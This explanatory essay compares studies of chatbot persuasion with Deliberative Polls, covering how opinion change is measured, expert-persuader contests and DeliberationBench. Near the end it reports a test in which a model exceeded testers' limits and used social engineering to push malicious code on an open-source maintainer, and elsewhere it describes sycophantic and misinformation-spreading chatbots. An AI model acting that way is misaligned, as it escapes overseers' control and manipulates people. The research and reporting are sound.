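# Comparing AI persuasion with diverse human group discussion: what a fair test would measure

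## What is being compared, and why one number is not enough

Conversations with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change people's opinions, as can discussion among people who disagree. Studies of AI persuasion usually ask a person to state an opinion, talk with a model and then state their opinion again. Political scientists have studied group discussion in much the same way since the 1990s, through organised events where ordinary citizens discuss public policy for a day or more. The two lines of research developed separately and report different quantities, so it is hard to tell from their results whether a chatbot influences people the way a good discussion does or in some worse way.

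Both AI persuasion and group discussion can change opinion a lot. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. *What is Deliberative Polling®?* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab) reports that at a 2011 discussion event in South Korea, the share of participants who supported humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 per cent. Few people would call the Korean result manipulation just because it was large.

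The size of a shift in opinion cannot show on its own whether the influence was good or bad. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt point out that a person who revises a view after learning accurate facts from a chatbot has probably benefited. If developers rewarded models for leaving opinions unchanged, the models might hinder users who wanted to reconsider.

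### A private chat and a Deliberative Poll

On the AI side, the usual setting is a short, private text conversation between one model and one listener, the person whose belief may change. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with expert persuaders, the median conversation about a policy issue lasted 14 minutes. No third person sees what the model writes or can object to it.

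The best-documented setting for human group discussion is the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988 to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Organisers have held more than 150 of them in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a large American one, "America in One Room", held in Dallas in September 2019.

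1. A polling organisation recruited a stratified random sample of 526 registered voters and surveyed them before they had seen any material. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).
2. The participants received briefing materials with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee had checked these for balance and accuracy.
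3. Organisers assigned people at random to small groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Trained moderators tried to cover the competing arguments without hinting at their own views.
4. Each group agreed on questions for panels of competing experts and put them to the panels in plenary sessions. Group discussions and plenaries alternated, and each lasted 90 minutes.
5. At the end the participants filled in the same questionnaire in confidence. They took no vote and did not try to reach a joint verdict, which should weaken the pressure to go along with the group.
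6. A control group of 844 people answered the questionnaire at about the same two times, without the briefings or the discussions.

The weekend covered five issue areas, each with one group session and one plenary, for a total of about fifteen hours. That is much longer than a 14-minute chat, but the participants shared the time. In a 90-minute session with 13 members, an equal split gives each person about seven minutes to speak, and each issue area had about nine proposals. The format can also run online. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyses events on a Stanford platform where groups of 5 to 12 people met with an automated moderator that ran a visible queue and gave each speaker up to 45 seconds at a time.

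A before-and-after difference in a Deliberative Poll reflects more than the talk in the small groups. *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell's account of the first Deliberative Poll (Manchester, 1994, on crime), treats everything between the two questionnaires as a single treatment. That includes conversations in corridors and bars, and the weeks of anticipation, when many participants began following the news and talking to their families about crime. The Manchester schedule included five and a half hours in small groups and five hours of questioning experts and politicians. Most of this has no real counterpart in a chat with a model.

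### The measures

Studies of persuasion usually report a persuasive effect, which is the average shift toward a stated position, relative to a control group, in percentage points on a 0–100 scale. If people who talk with a persuader move from 50 to 60 and the control group moves from 50 to 52, the effect is 8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues use an active control, in which the control group also has a conversation, but about an unrelated subject. This removes any shift that comes from simply having a conversation or from answering the same question twice.

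The control group in Dallas was not active in this sense, since its members only filled in questionnaires. But a Deliberative Poll can have an active control. J-PAL, a research network that runs and catalogues randomised trials, describes one in which groups discussed two subjects, an airport and the sharing of tax revenue, in random order. Researchers surveyed everyone halfway through, when each half of the sample had discussed only one subject. J-PAL reports that opinions on revenue sharing had shifted dramatically among those who had discussed it and had not changed among the rest. This is good evidence that the discussions and expert sessions on the subject caused most of the change, rather than the news or anticipation of the event.

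Research on group discussion adds measures that don't depend on a target position. Each person's change is their rating after minus their rating before. Net change is the average of these changes, so movements in opposite directions cancel out. Gross change is the average of their absolute values, which shows how far people moved regardless of direction. Spread is the standard deviation of opinions in the group, which falls when people converge. The partisan gap is the distance between the average opinions of two parties' supporters.

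A small example shows how much these measures can differ. Ten people rate a proposal from 0 to 10. Five of them, all from one party, start at 3, and five from the other party start at 7, so the average is 5 and the spread is 2. If discussion brings everyone to 5, each person moves two points and gross change is 2, but the movements cancel and net change is 0. If instead the people at 3 go to 1 and the people at 7 go to 9, net and gross change are the same as in the first case, but the spread doubles to 4. If the two camps persuade each other and swap places, gross change is 4, but net change is 0 and the spread is still 2.

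| Outcome | Average | Net change | Gross change | Spread | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 5 | – | – | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone moves to 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Camps move to 1 and 9 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Camps swap places | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that nothing had happened in any of the three cases. The swap doesn't show up in the spread or the partisan gap either, even though everyone has changed sides. Goyal and colleagues therefore propose also measuring the correlation between people's rank order before and after. It stays at 1 if everyone shifts together or the whole distribution shrinks, and drops when people change places relative to one another.

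Real data contain milder versions of this. In Manchester, average support for the death penalty was 3.80 on a five-point scale before the event and 3.79 after it, but Luskin and colleagues found that only 58 per cent of participants gave the same answer both times. Whether that matters depends on the purpose. Han, Fishkin and Luskin, in *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change*, argue that net change counts for more in a democracy, because elections and policies stay the same if the totals do. They still see some value in each person reaching a considered view. Across 22 Deliberative Polls, they found that significant net change was much more common than not.

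Gross change has its own weakness, because it also counts inconsistency in people's answers. Someone who answers 6 one week and 7 the next adds a full point without having been persuaded, and these fluctuations can't cancel out because the measure ignores direction. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports that people moved 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale after chatting with a model about US political issues, and 1.30 points on questions about AI. Some of that movement would presumably have occurred without the chat.

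Measuring spread requires a control group just as much. In the two online Deliberative Polls for which Goyal and colleagues had one, people who only took the survey twice consistently converged, while those who deliberated converged on some questions and moved apart on others. Without a control group, researchers could easily credit discussion with convergence that retaking the survey would have produced anyway.

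A narrower partisan gap can mislead in a different way, because it suggests compromise even when there was none. In Dallas, Republicans' average support for reducing the number of refugees resettled in the US fell from 7.05 to 4.72. Democrats' support fell too, from 3.30 to 2.39. The gap shrank from 3.75 to 2.33 because Republicans' support fell much further.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports several of these quantities from one experiment. It compares groups whose members prepared for a discussion with an AI-guided exercise against groups in two other conditions. Individuals moved almost the same total distance in all three (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points), and the direction did not differ either. But the distance between a group's most extreme members narrowed most after the AI-guided preparation. The paper takes the similar totals as a sign that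 the AI did not steer people. The similar direction is better evidence of that, because a steered group and an unsteered one could move equally far in different directions.

### Advocates and discussion partners

A model's effect on opinion depends partly on its instructions. An advocate is a person or model told to move the listener toward an assigned position. The chatbot that favoured Harris was an advocate, as were all the human and AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest. A discussion partner talks the issue through without an assigned position. Hewitt and colleagues asked their participants to treat the model this way.

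Members of a Deliberative Poll are closer to discussion partners. They argue for their own opinions, but no organiser has told them which view to promote, and other members can argue back. An AI advocate differs from such a group both in being an AI and in having been told to persuade, so if it produces the larger shift, either difference could be the cause. The instruction to persuade does seem to matter, since the shifts in *DeliberationBench* were modest compared with those in earlier studies that told models to persuade.

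Removing the instruction to persuade does not make a model neutral, however. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI-written history summaries shifted readers' social and political opinions, even when the questions were neutral and the facts accurate. Selection and emphasis can apparently have some of the same effect as advocacy. The persuasive effect is also harder to apply when the model has no assigned position, because there is no target to measure the shift toward. Researchers then use net change for each proposal instead.

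### Three meanings of "diverse"

The human side of the comparison is meant to be a diverse group, but "diverse" has several meanings. Harrison and Klein (2007), in *What's the Difference?*, divide diversity into separation (differences of opinion), variety (differences of information and experience) and disparity (differences of status and resources). Jehn, Northcraft and Neale (1999), in *Why differences make a difference*, a study of 92 workgroups, distinguish differences in social category, values and information. The three meanings that matter most for group discussion are differences in starting opinions, backgrounds and private information.

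The ten people at 3 and 7 start with different opinions. Without those differences, members have little to argue about, and like-minded groups tend to move toward a more extreme version of what they already thought.

Demographic background is a poor guide to the other ways in which group members differ. "People tend to think of diversity as simply demographic", Neale told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (1999). *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking* summarises earlier research in which differences in knowledge and skill generally helped groups perform, while demographic differences had mixed effects.

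Different private information means that members know different relevant facts. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others do not. Each person therefore has two facts against the suspect and one in favor, and leans toward guilty. If they share everything they know, they have three exonerating facts against two incriminating ones and should acquit. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile, because the right answer appears only if members share what each alone knows. Groups rarely find it, according to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, and a common explanation is that people mostly mention and repeat the facts everyone already has.

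The three jurors start with the same opinion, so a survey of their views would class them as uniform, even though they have a lot to tell one another. A room split evenly between Democrats and Republicans might look diverse in the same survey but have little to share, if everyone had read the same briefing and knew little else. Calling an experimental condition a "diverse group" therefore doesn't specify whether its members differ in opinion, in information, or in both. A single chatbot could supply facts that nobody in a small group knows, but the listener still wouldn't be talking to anyone who actually holds the opposing view.

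### Five views of what to measure

Researchers disagree about which outcome should decide the comparison. Those who study persuasion as a capability measure how far people shift toward an assigned position, and ask whether AI or humans can produce the larger shift. Hewitt and colleagues instead measure whether a model moves average opinion on each issue in the same direction as a Deliberative Poll did. Others consider influence good when people end up believing what is true, so they check people's beliefs against known facts. Researchers who study collective judgement measure the accuracy of the crowd as a whole, which can get worse even while individual members improve. Many theorists of deliberation would measure the quality of the reasoning, meaning whether people justify their claims, answer objections and treat opponents with respect, regardless of where their opinions settle.

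## Measure how far AI moves people against the best human persuaders

One way to compare AI with human influence is to hold a contest. Researchers randomly assign each listener to an AI or a human advocate, have both advocates argue for the same position, and measure which moves opinion further. Random assignment makes the two groups of listeners alike on average at the start, so any sizeable difference afterwards comes from the conversations. Each side's result is a single number, its persuasive effect, which researchers can measure without deciding what people ought to believe. For example, they can test who is better at moving people toward the view that Britain should keep its monarchy, even though nobody has a correct answer to check against.

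A contest also bears directly on misuse. A political campaign or a gang of fraudsters choosing between human staff and a chatbot wants to know which moves people further, and so does anyone trying to stop them. For that purpose, the AI should compete against the best persuaders that money can hire, but the early contests used weaker ones.

### Early contests

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, recruited 820 people in the United States to debate either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4 by text for ten minutes. Each participant argued an assigned side of one of 30 propositions, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, and rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In some debates, one side could see the opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political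 affiliation, and use these details to tailor its arguments.

With this personal information, GPT-4 had 81.7 per cent higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement with its side. The percentage increase in the number of people moved would be smaller. For example, if 30 in 100 participants moved toward a human opponent, about 44 in 100 would move toward GPT-4. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 21.3 per cent higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The human opponents were crowd workers who were paid £2.50 and debated once, so the study shows only that GPT-4 could beat an ordinary stranger when it knew something about the listener.

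A team at the University of Zurich then ran a test on a real forum without permission. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a symbol called a delta to replies they find convincing. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team posted replies there without disclosing that an AI had written them. The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reports that 17 per cent of the replies earned a delta, compared with 3 per cent of human replies. The rate was 18 per cent when another model had first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments.

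The people on the forum had not agreed to take part in an experiment. They came to argue with other people, but the researchers profiled some of them and planned to tell the community about the experiment only after it ended. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher read every reply before it went up, but neither safeguard replaces consent.

The results are also weaker evidence than they look. The team randomised only which version of the AI answered each post. The human replies came from whoever happened to respond, so the comparison between AI and people was not randomised. Another model chose each AI reply over 15 other drafts in a knockout, while the human average included every casual remark made directly under a post. The team left out more than half of the 1,061 posts it had answered, because they later disappeared from the forum. Still, the personalised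 replies did about as well as the top 2 per cent of the forum's most successful users, which is hard to explain by a weak baseline alone.

### OpenAI's ranking against human replies

OpenAI used the same forum for its own safety tests, but without posting on it. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, a report on a model from early 2025, describes the procedure:

1. OpenAI collected existing posts from the forum, along with persuasive replies that people had written to them.
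2. Its models wrote their own replies to the same posts.
3. Human raters read each post with either a human or an AI reply and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5.
4. From 3,000 such ratings, OpenAI worked out how likely a random AI reply was to score higher than a random human one. It called this probability the model's percentile.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentile. OpenAI rated o3-mini's persuasion risk "medium" and said clearly superhuman performance would mean scoring far above the 95th percentile.

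The raters in this test were third parties, and nobody checked whether the original poster or anyone else had changed their mind. The percentile therefore measured how persuasive an argument looked, which may differ from how much it persuades people. The comparison was also with a random human reply, so a high percentile did not mean that a model could beat an expert.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its main safety policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the company decided that persuasion did not fit. It added that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it relies instead on its rules for how models should behave, restrictions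 on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse.

Critics objected to the change. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that society needs to respond to persuasion but argues that OpenAI still has a duty to track it. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. By July 2026 the framework ratings in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement.

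### Four experiments with expert persuaders

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of seven early studies. The meta-analysis found that AI and people were about equally persuasive on average, but results varied widely by model, format and topic. Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models against much stronger human persuaders in experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

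In the first three experiments, listeners chatted by text with an advocate for one of ten British policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy, allowing more immigrants or raising the state pension age. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was a person or a model. The AI advocates were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade mainly by giving information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. The active control was also a chat with a model.

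The researchers compared AI with four groups of people. The first was 132 ordinary crowd workers. The second was the most persuasive tenth or so from a three-week knockout tournament, in which 1,154 crowd workers took part in 9,475 conversations. The third was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which positions everyone would argue, and each did about eight hours of paid research. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers and received the issues a week in advance.

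The human persuaders had a financial incentive to try. The best four in each of the three selected groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned an average bonus of about £8 per conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI.

| Human advocates | Number | Hourly pay | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
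| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's effect was about 12.9 points. Skill helped the humans, since the debaters moved people nearly twice as far as random laypeople did, but the debaters still moved people less than the AI did. The researchers estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 points, four below the AI's average in those experiments. The AI also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

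The AI's lead was larger among listeners who initially favoured the position less (8.7 points, against 3.7 among those who favoured it more). Part of this difference may come from the limits of the scale, because someone who starts at 90 out of 100 has little room to move up. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more). They may have had more to learn or been less able to spot a bad argument.

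### Why the AI won

In the second experiment the researchers tried to close the gap, first by coaching the humans. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards their messages were 19 per cent longer and they made 54 per cent more checkable factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, to 9.7, and the rise could be chance. Compared with the AI's results in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it.

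In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The researchers call this rate of producing text throughput. They then limited some of the AI advocates to about 51 words per message, with a delay of about 92 seconds, and the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error under two points either way.

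The models followed the word limit only loosely, so the researchers changed each model's target length every day. The new target was (E − pM) / (1 − p), where E is the debaters' average message length, p is the share of conversations already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. For example, if the goal was 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first half of its conversations, its target for the second half would be 42. This method matches only the average length, so individual messages could still differ.

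Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput matters because it lets the AI fit in more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between human and AI advocates. Listeners' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of how much they enjoyed the chat or felt understood.

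This is good evidence that volume matters, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people. The 89 per cent figure describes a handful of group averages, not individual conversations. The slowdown cut length, speed and factual content together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The debaters' figures also fit the explanation poorly. If 1.6 extra claims per conversation amounted to a 54 per cent increase, as the paper reports, the coached debaters made fewer than five. They still matched an AI that made 12, so they seem to have been more persuasive per claim.

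The platform also favoured fast typists. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, and human advocates could not start typing until the listener had replied. A real campaign could give its staff prepared answers to paste in. Speech would also change the contest, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud. These experiments don't show whether the AI would keep its lead in spoken conversation, which is how most group discussion takes place.

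An advocate who makes more claims does not necessarily make more true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues ran the advocates' claims through an automated fact-checker, some models were more accurate on average than the humans and others were far less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier experiment without human opponents, compared the persuasiveness and accuracy of models across more than 91,000 conversations. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the bots that gave the most information also gave the most misinformation.

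### Donations, durability and the world outside

The fourth experiment tested whether listeners would give away money, whereas moving a slider on a survey costs them nothing. After a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, they could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. The model's instructions were to explain what donations achieve.

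According to the June 2026 version of the paper, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. The AI's lead of 10.8 pence is very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's claim that AI was nearly three times as effective is much less certain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 13 pence. The stakes were also small, and a person who gives away pennies from a bonus might behave differently when asked for a monthly payment.

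The AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points in a follow-up survey in September 2026, five to ten months later for most listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues, who had not planned the survey in advance, report it in a November 2026 revision. The human advocates' effects had also faded, and when people from the fourth experiment received another £1, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. A conversation shortly before a vote could still matter, and the study did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

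Some writers doubt that the AI's lead means much outside the laboratory. Tadepalli argues that every campaign and intelligence agency has access to persuasive models, yet there is no evidence that these models have persuaded people on a large scale. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, makes a similar argument about professional persuaders, and also counts building relationships, attracting attention and influencing whole populations as persuasion. A short chat with a stranger involves none of these. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Their listeners were paid to pay attention for a quarter of an hour, which few voters would do for a campaign's chatbot, and people may find a friend more convincing than any stranger.

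These doubts are reasonable, but they are about how often AI gets the chance to persuade. They do little to weaken the finding that a current model moves people further than an expert does once they are paying attention to a text conversation.

### One advocate is not a group

A more basic problem with comparing the contest to group discussion is that every human persuader argued alone with a single listener. If a persuader exaggerated the cost of immigration, only the listener could object.

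This affects the measure as well as the setting. Suppose two debaters, each able to move a listener eight points, argue opposite sides in front of the same person. The listener may well end up where they started, so the measured effect would be zero, even though they have heard two strong cases and may understand the issue much better. On this measure, almost any balanced discussion would score lower than almost any advocate.

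The AI's 12.9 points are also not comparable to the shifts seen in Deliberative Polls. The Dallas Republicans' shift on refugees was larger, equivalent to 23 points on a 0–100 scale, but that figure is for one party on one proposal after a whole weekend, without subtracting the control group's change.

An experiment that didn't assign people sides gave a different result from the contests. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) had people in Israel discuss five policy questions on Telegram with another person or a bot. The human pairs were told only to cover all five questions. The bot, which ran on GPT-4, was given randomly chosen opinions and told to be assertive while acknowledging counterarguments. People changed 23.6 per cent of their yes-or-no answers after talking with a person and 19.2 per cent after talking with the bot, but the difference was not statistically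 significant.

An ordinary person who had not been asked to persuade apparently did about as well as an assertive model. But the study is too small to rely on, with only 50 participants in each condition, and it used an older model. It also had no control group, so some of the changed answers may reflect inconsistency rather than persuasion. Inconsistency alone would not explain, however, why people changed their answers more often when their partner had disagreed with them at the start. The study also tested pairs, not groups. No experiment described here assigns some people to hear an AI advocate and others to join a discussion among several people who disagree.

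### When a larger shift is worse

The contest's other weakness is that it counts every shift toward the assigned position as a success. An AI that moves people toward supporting a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory gets the same score as one that moves them equally far toward opposing it, even though at most one of the two can have improved people's judgement.

How the shift comes about matters too. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. A model that invents statistics could move listeners by the same 12.9 points as one that cites real ones. Since Hackenburg and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between models, ranking models by persuasive effect alone could put a less truthful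 model above a more truthful one. They also point out that much existing political advocacy is misleading, so an inaccurate chatbot might still be an improvement on the leaflet or speech it replaces.

Defenders of the contest can accept all of this and reply that we have to know a capability before we can judge its use. If AI had moved people by half a point, there would be little need to worry about whether its influence was good. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) takes this approach, examining what AI can get people to do. It describes one of the institute's own tests, in the summer of 2026, in which a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what the testers had allowed. Among other things, the model used social engineering to try to get the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious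 code. Anyone who has to guard against that needs to know how persuasive models are, regardless of what philosophers decide about good influence.

That is a good reason to run such contests and repeat them as models improve. But a contest cannot show whether participants would have changed their views the same way after hearing from people on the other side.

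## Measure whether AI moves people the way deliberation does

*DeliberationBench* is the fullest attempt so far to use human group discussion as the standard for AI influence. Hewitt and colleagues took policy proposals that Americans had already discussed in Deliberative Polls and had other Americans discuss them with a chatbot. They then compared how average opinion on each proposal moved in the two settings.

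A supporter and an opponent of a wealth tax will probably never agree on which way a chatbot should move people's opinions. But they may agree that some ways of changing minds are fair, such as reading balanced briefings, hearing from people on the other side and questioning experts. If so, they can accept the resulting shift in opinion as a standard without first settling who is right about the tax. In a piece for a general audience, the same three researchers (Kroner Dale and colleagues) claim that an AI system's influence on a user should resemble that of a Deliberative Poll on the same topic.

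The researchers worry that AI could favour one political side, pull people's beliefs away from the truth or bypass their judgement. They think a Deliberative Poll guards against all three because talking with people who disagree is not a left-wing or right-wing activity, participants usually learn something, and they change their minds mainly because they hear reasons they accept.

In this argument, Kroner Dale and colleagues openly assume that most of the opinion change in a Deliberative Poll comes from information, reflection and discussion rather than something like group pressure. They also concede that someone has to choose what goes into the briefings, and that the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, so people with other traditions may not accept it as a standard.

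### Four polls and 4,088 chats

The human side of the comparison comes from four Deliberative Polls with 2,460 participants in the United States.

| Deliberative Poll | US participants | Topics used |
|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | Tax reform, benefit reform |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | Fossil fuel emission targets, alternative energy |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform (2022) | 582 | Ranked choice voting, rules that make voting easier or harder |
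| Meta Community Forum (2023) | 393 | Six topics about how AI chatbots should behave |

Hewitt and colleagues selected 65 proposals from these events, 29 about US policy and 36 about chatbots. One proposal would give every adult $1,000 a month, and another would let chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling them. The researchers left out immigration and many other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the polls.

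For the AI side, they recruited 4,088 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

1. Each person rated the proposals in one randomly chosen topic from 0 to 10.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. They did not reveal which model it was.
3. Three quarters of the participants talked with the model about their topic. The instructions encouraged them to explore their own views and treat the chatbot as a discussion partner. The remaining quarter, an active control group, talked with it about travel.
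4. After sending between two and ten messages, everyone rated the proposals again.

The researchers wanted to measure the models' ordinary behaviour, so in the policy chats they instructed the models only not to disclose their name or maker. These chats lasted ten minutes on average. About 44 per cent of the people who had them said the chatbot had changed their views.

Nobody took part in both a poll and a chat, so the study cannot compare how the same person responded to each. Instead, it compares each proposal's average change in support in the polls with its average change after the chats. The researchers tested whether the two averages were correlated across proposals, meaning that proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after the chats.

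A correlation can miss important differences in how far, and in which direction, opinion moved. Suppose opinion on three proposals moved by +1.0, +0.4 and −0.2 points in a poll, and by +0.2, −0.1 and −0.4 points after chats. The correlation is a perfect 1, because each chat shift is half the poll shift minus 0.3. But the chats moved people much less on the first proposal and in the opposite direction on the second. A positive correlation therefore shows only that the chats and the polls tended to favour the same proposals relative to the others.

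### How good the match was

Opinion shifts after the chats were positively associated with shifts in the polls, for the US policy proposals (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The association also held within political parties and among people with similar starting opinions.

Among the people who had talked about travel, Hewitt and colleagues found no evidence of an association (p = 0.46 for US policy and 0.26 for chatbots). They conclude that discussing the topic produced the match. The control group was especially important for the chatbot proposals, because people could learn about chatbots by using one for ten minutes, whatever they discussed.

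The p-values do not measure how closely the chat shifts matched the poll shifts. With 29 and 36 proposals, a correlation of a little over 0.4 would give similar p-values in a simple test that treated every proposal as independent. The poll shifts would then account for less than a fifth of the variation in the chat shifts. The real relationship is probably stronger, because random error in both sets of averages weakens the correlation.

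But the proposals are not independent. Three of the 29 on US policy ask about ranked choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates, for local, state and congressional elections. Someone who comes to like the system will probably raise all three ratings, so the three together provide little more evidence than one would. The same people also rated every proposal in a topic, so if they were unusual by chance, all the averages for that topic would be off.

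A standard remedy is to cluster the analysis by topic, which means treating proposals in the same topic as related when calculating the uncertainty. Hewitt and colleagues report doing this when they tested for a change in spread, but they do not mention it for the main association. In the worst case, proposals in the same topic would all provide the same information, so each set would contain only six independent pieces of evidence, and a correlation of 0.43 would have a p-value of about 0.4. The true p-value should be well below that, since opinions can still move differently on proposals in the same topic. The association also appeared in two sets of proposals on unrelated subjects, which makes chance a less likely explanation than either set's p-value alone would suggest.

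The comparison with the control group also has a weakness, because finding a significant result in one group but not the other does not establish that the groups differ. Each topic had about 256 people in the policy chats but only about 85 in the travel chats, so the control group's averages were noisier and any association in them was harder to detect. The paper reports no direct test of the difference between the groups. Such a test could subtract the control group's average change on each proposal from the change after the policy chats, then correlate the remainder with the poll shifts.

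### Opinions converged in the polls but not after the chats

The spread of opinions rose after the chats, by 0.11 points on the US policy proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, but fell by 0.13 points in the polls. The partisan gap shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the chats (+0.03, p = 0.71). The researchers had not planned the partisan gap analysis in advance.

It is unclear whether talking about the topics pushed people apart. The rise in spread was statistically significant on its own, but not significantly different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07).

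Some of the fall in spread in the polls may also have come from retaking the survey. Goyal and colleagues found that, across the four countries in the 2023 Meta event, the variance of opinions (the square of the spread) fell by 9.3 per cent on the median question among those who deliberated and by 5.8 per cent among those who only answered the survey twice. So more than half of the narrowing would probably have happened without any discussion. If the same holds for the American participants, the contrast between chats and polls on the chatbot proposals is smaller than it looks.

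Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference. A chatbot may tell users what they want to hear, while a person with opposing views is less likely to. The researchers did not test this explanation, but other studies make it plausible. *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) describes Brazilian research in which all 21 models studied shifted toward a user's political views when information about those views was available to them.

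Rathje, Ye and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested how sycophantic chatbots affect people in three experiments with 3,285 participants. In the first, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version told to affirm their perspective, one told to question it, or one given no special instructions, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. People became more extreme and more certain after talking with the affirming chatbots, and less so after talking with the questioning ones. The third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation. A one-sided choice of facts mainly explained the change in people's attitudes, while validation mainly explained how much they enjoyed the chat.

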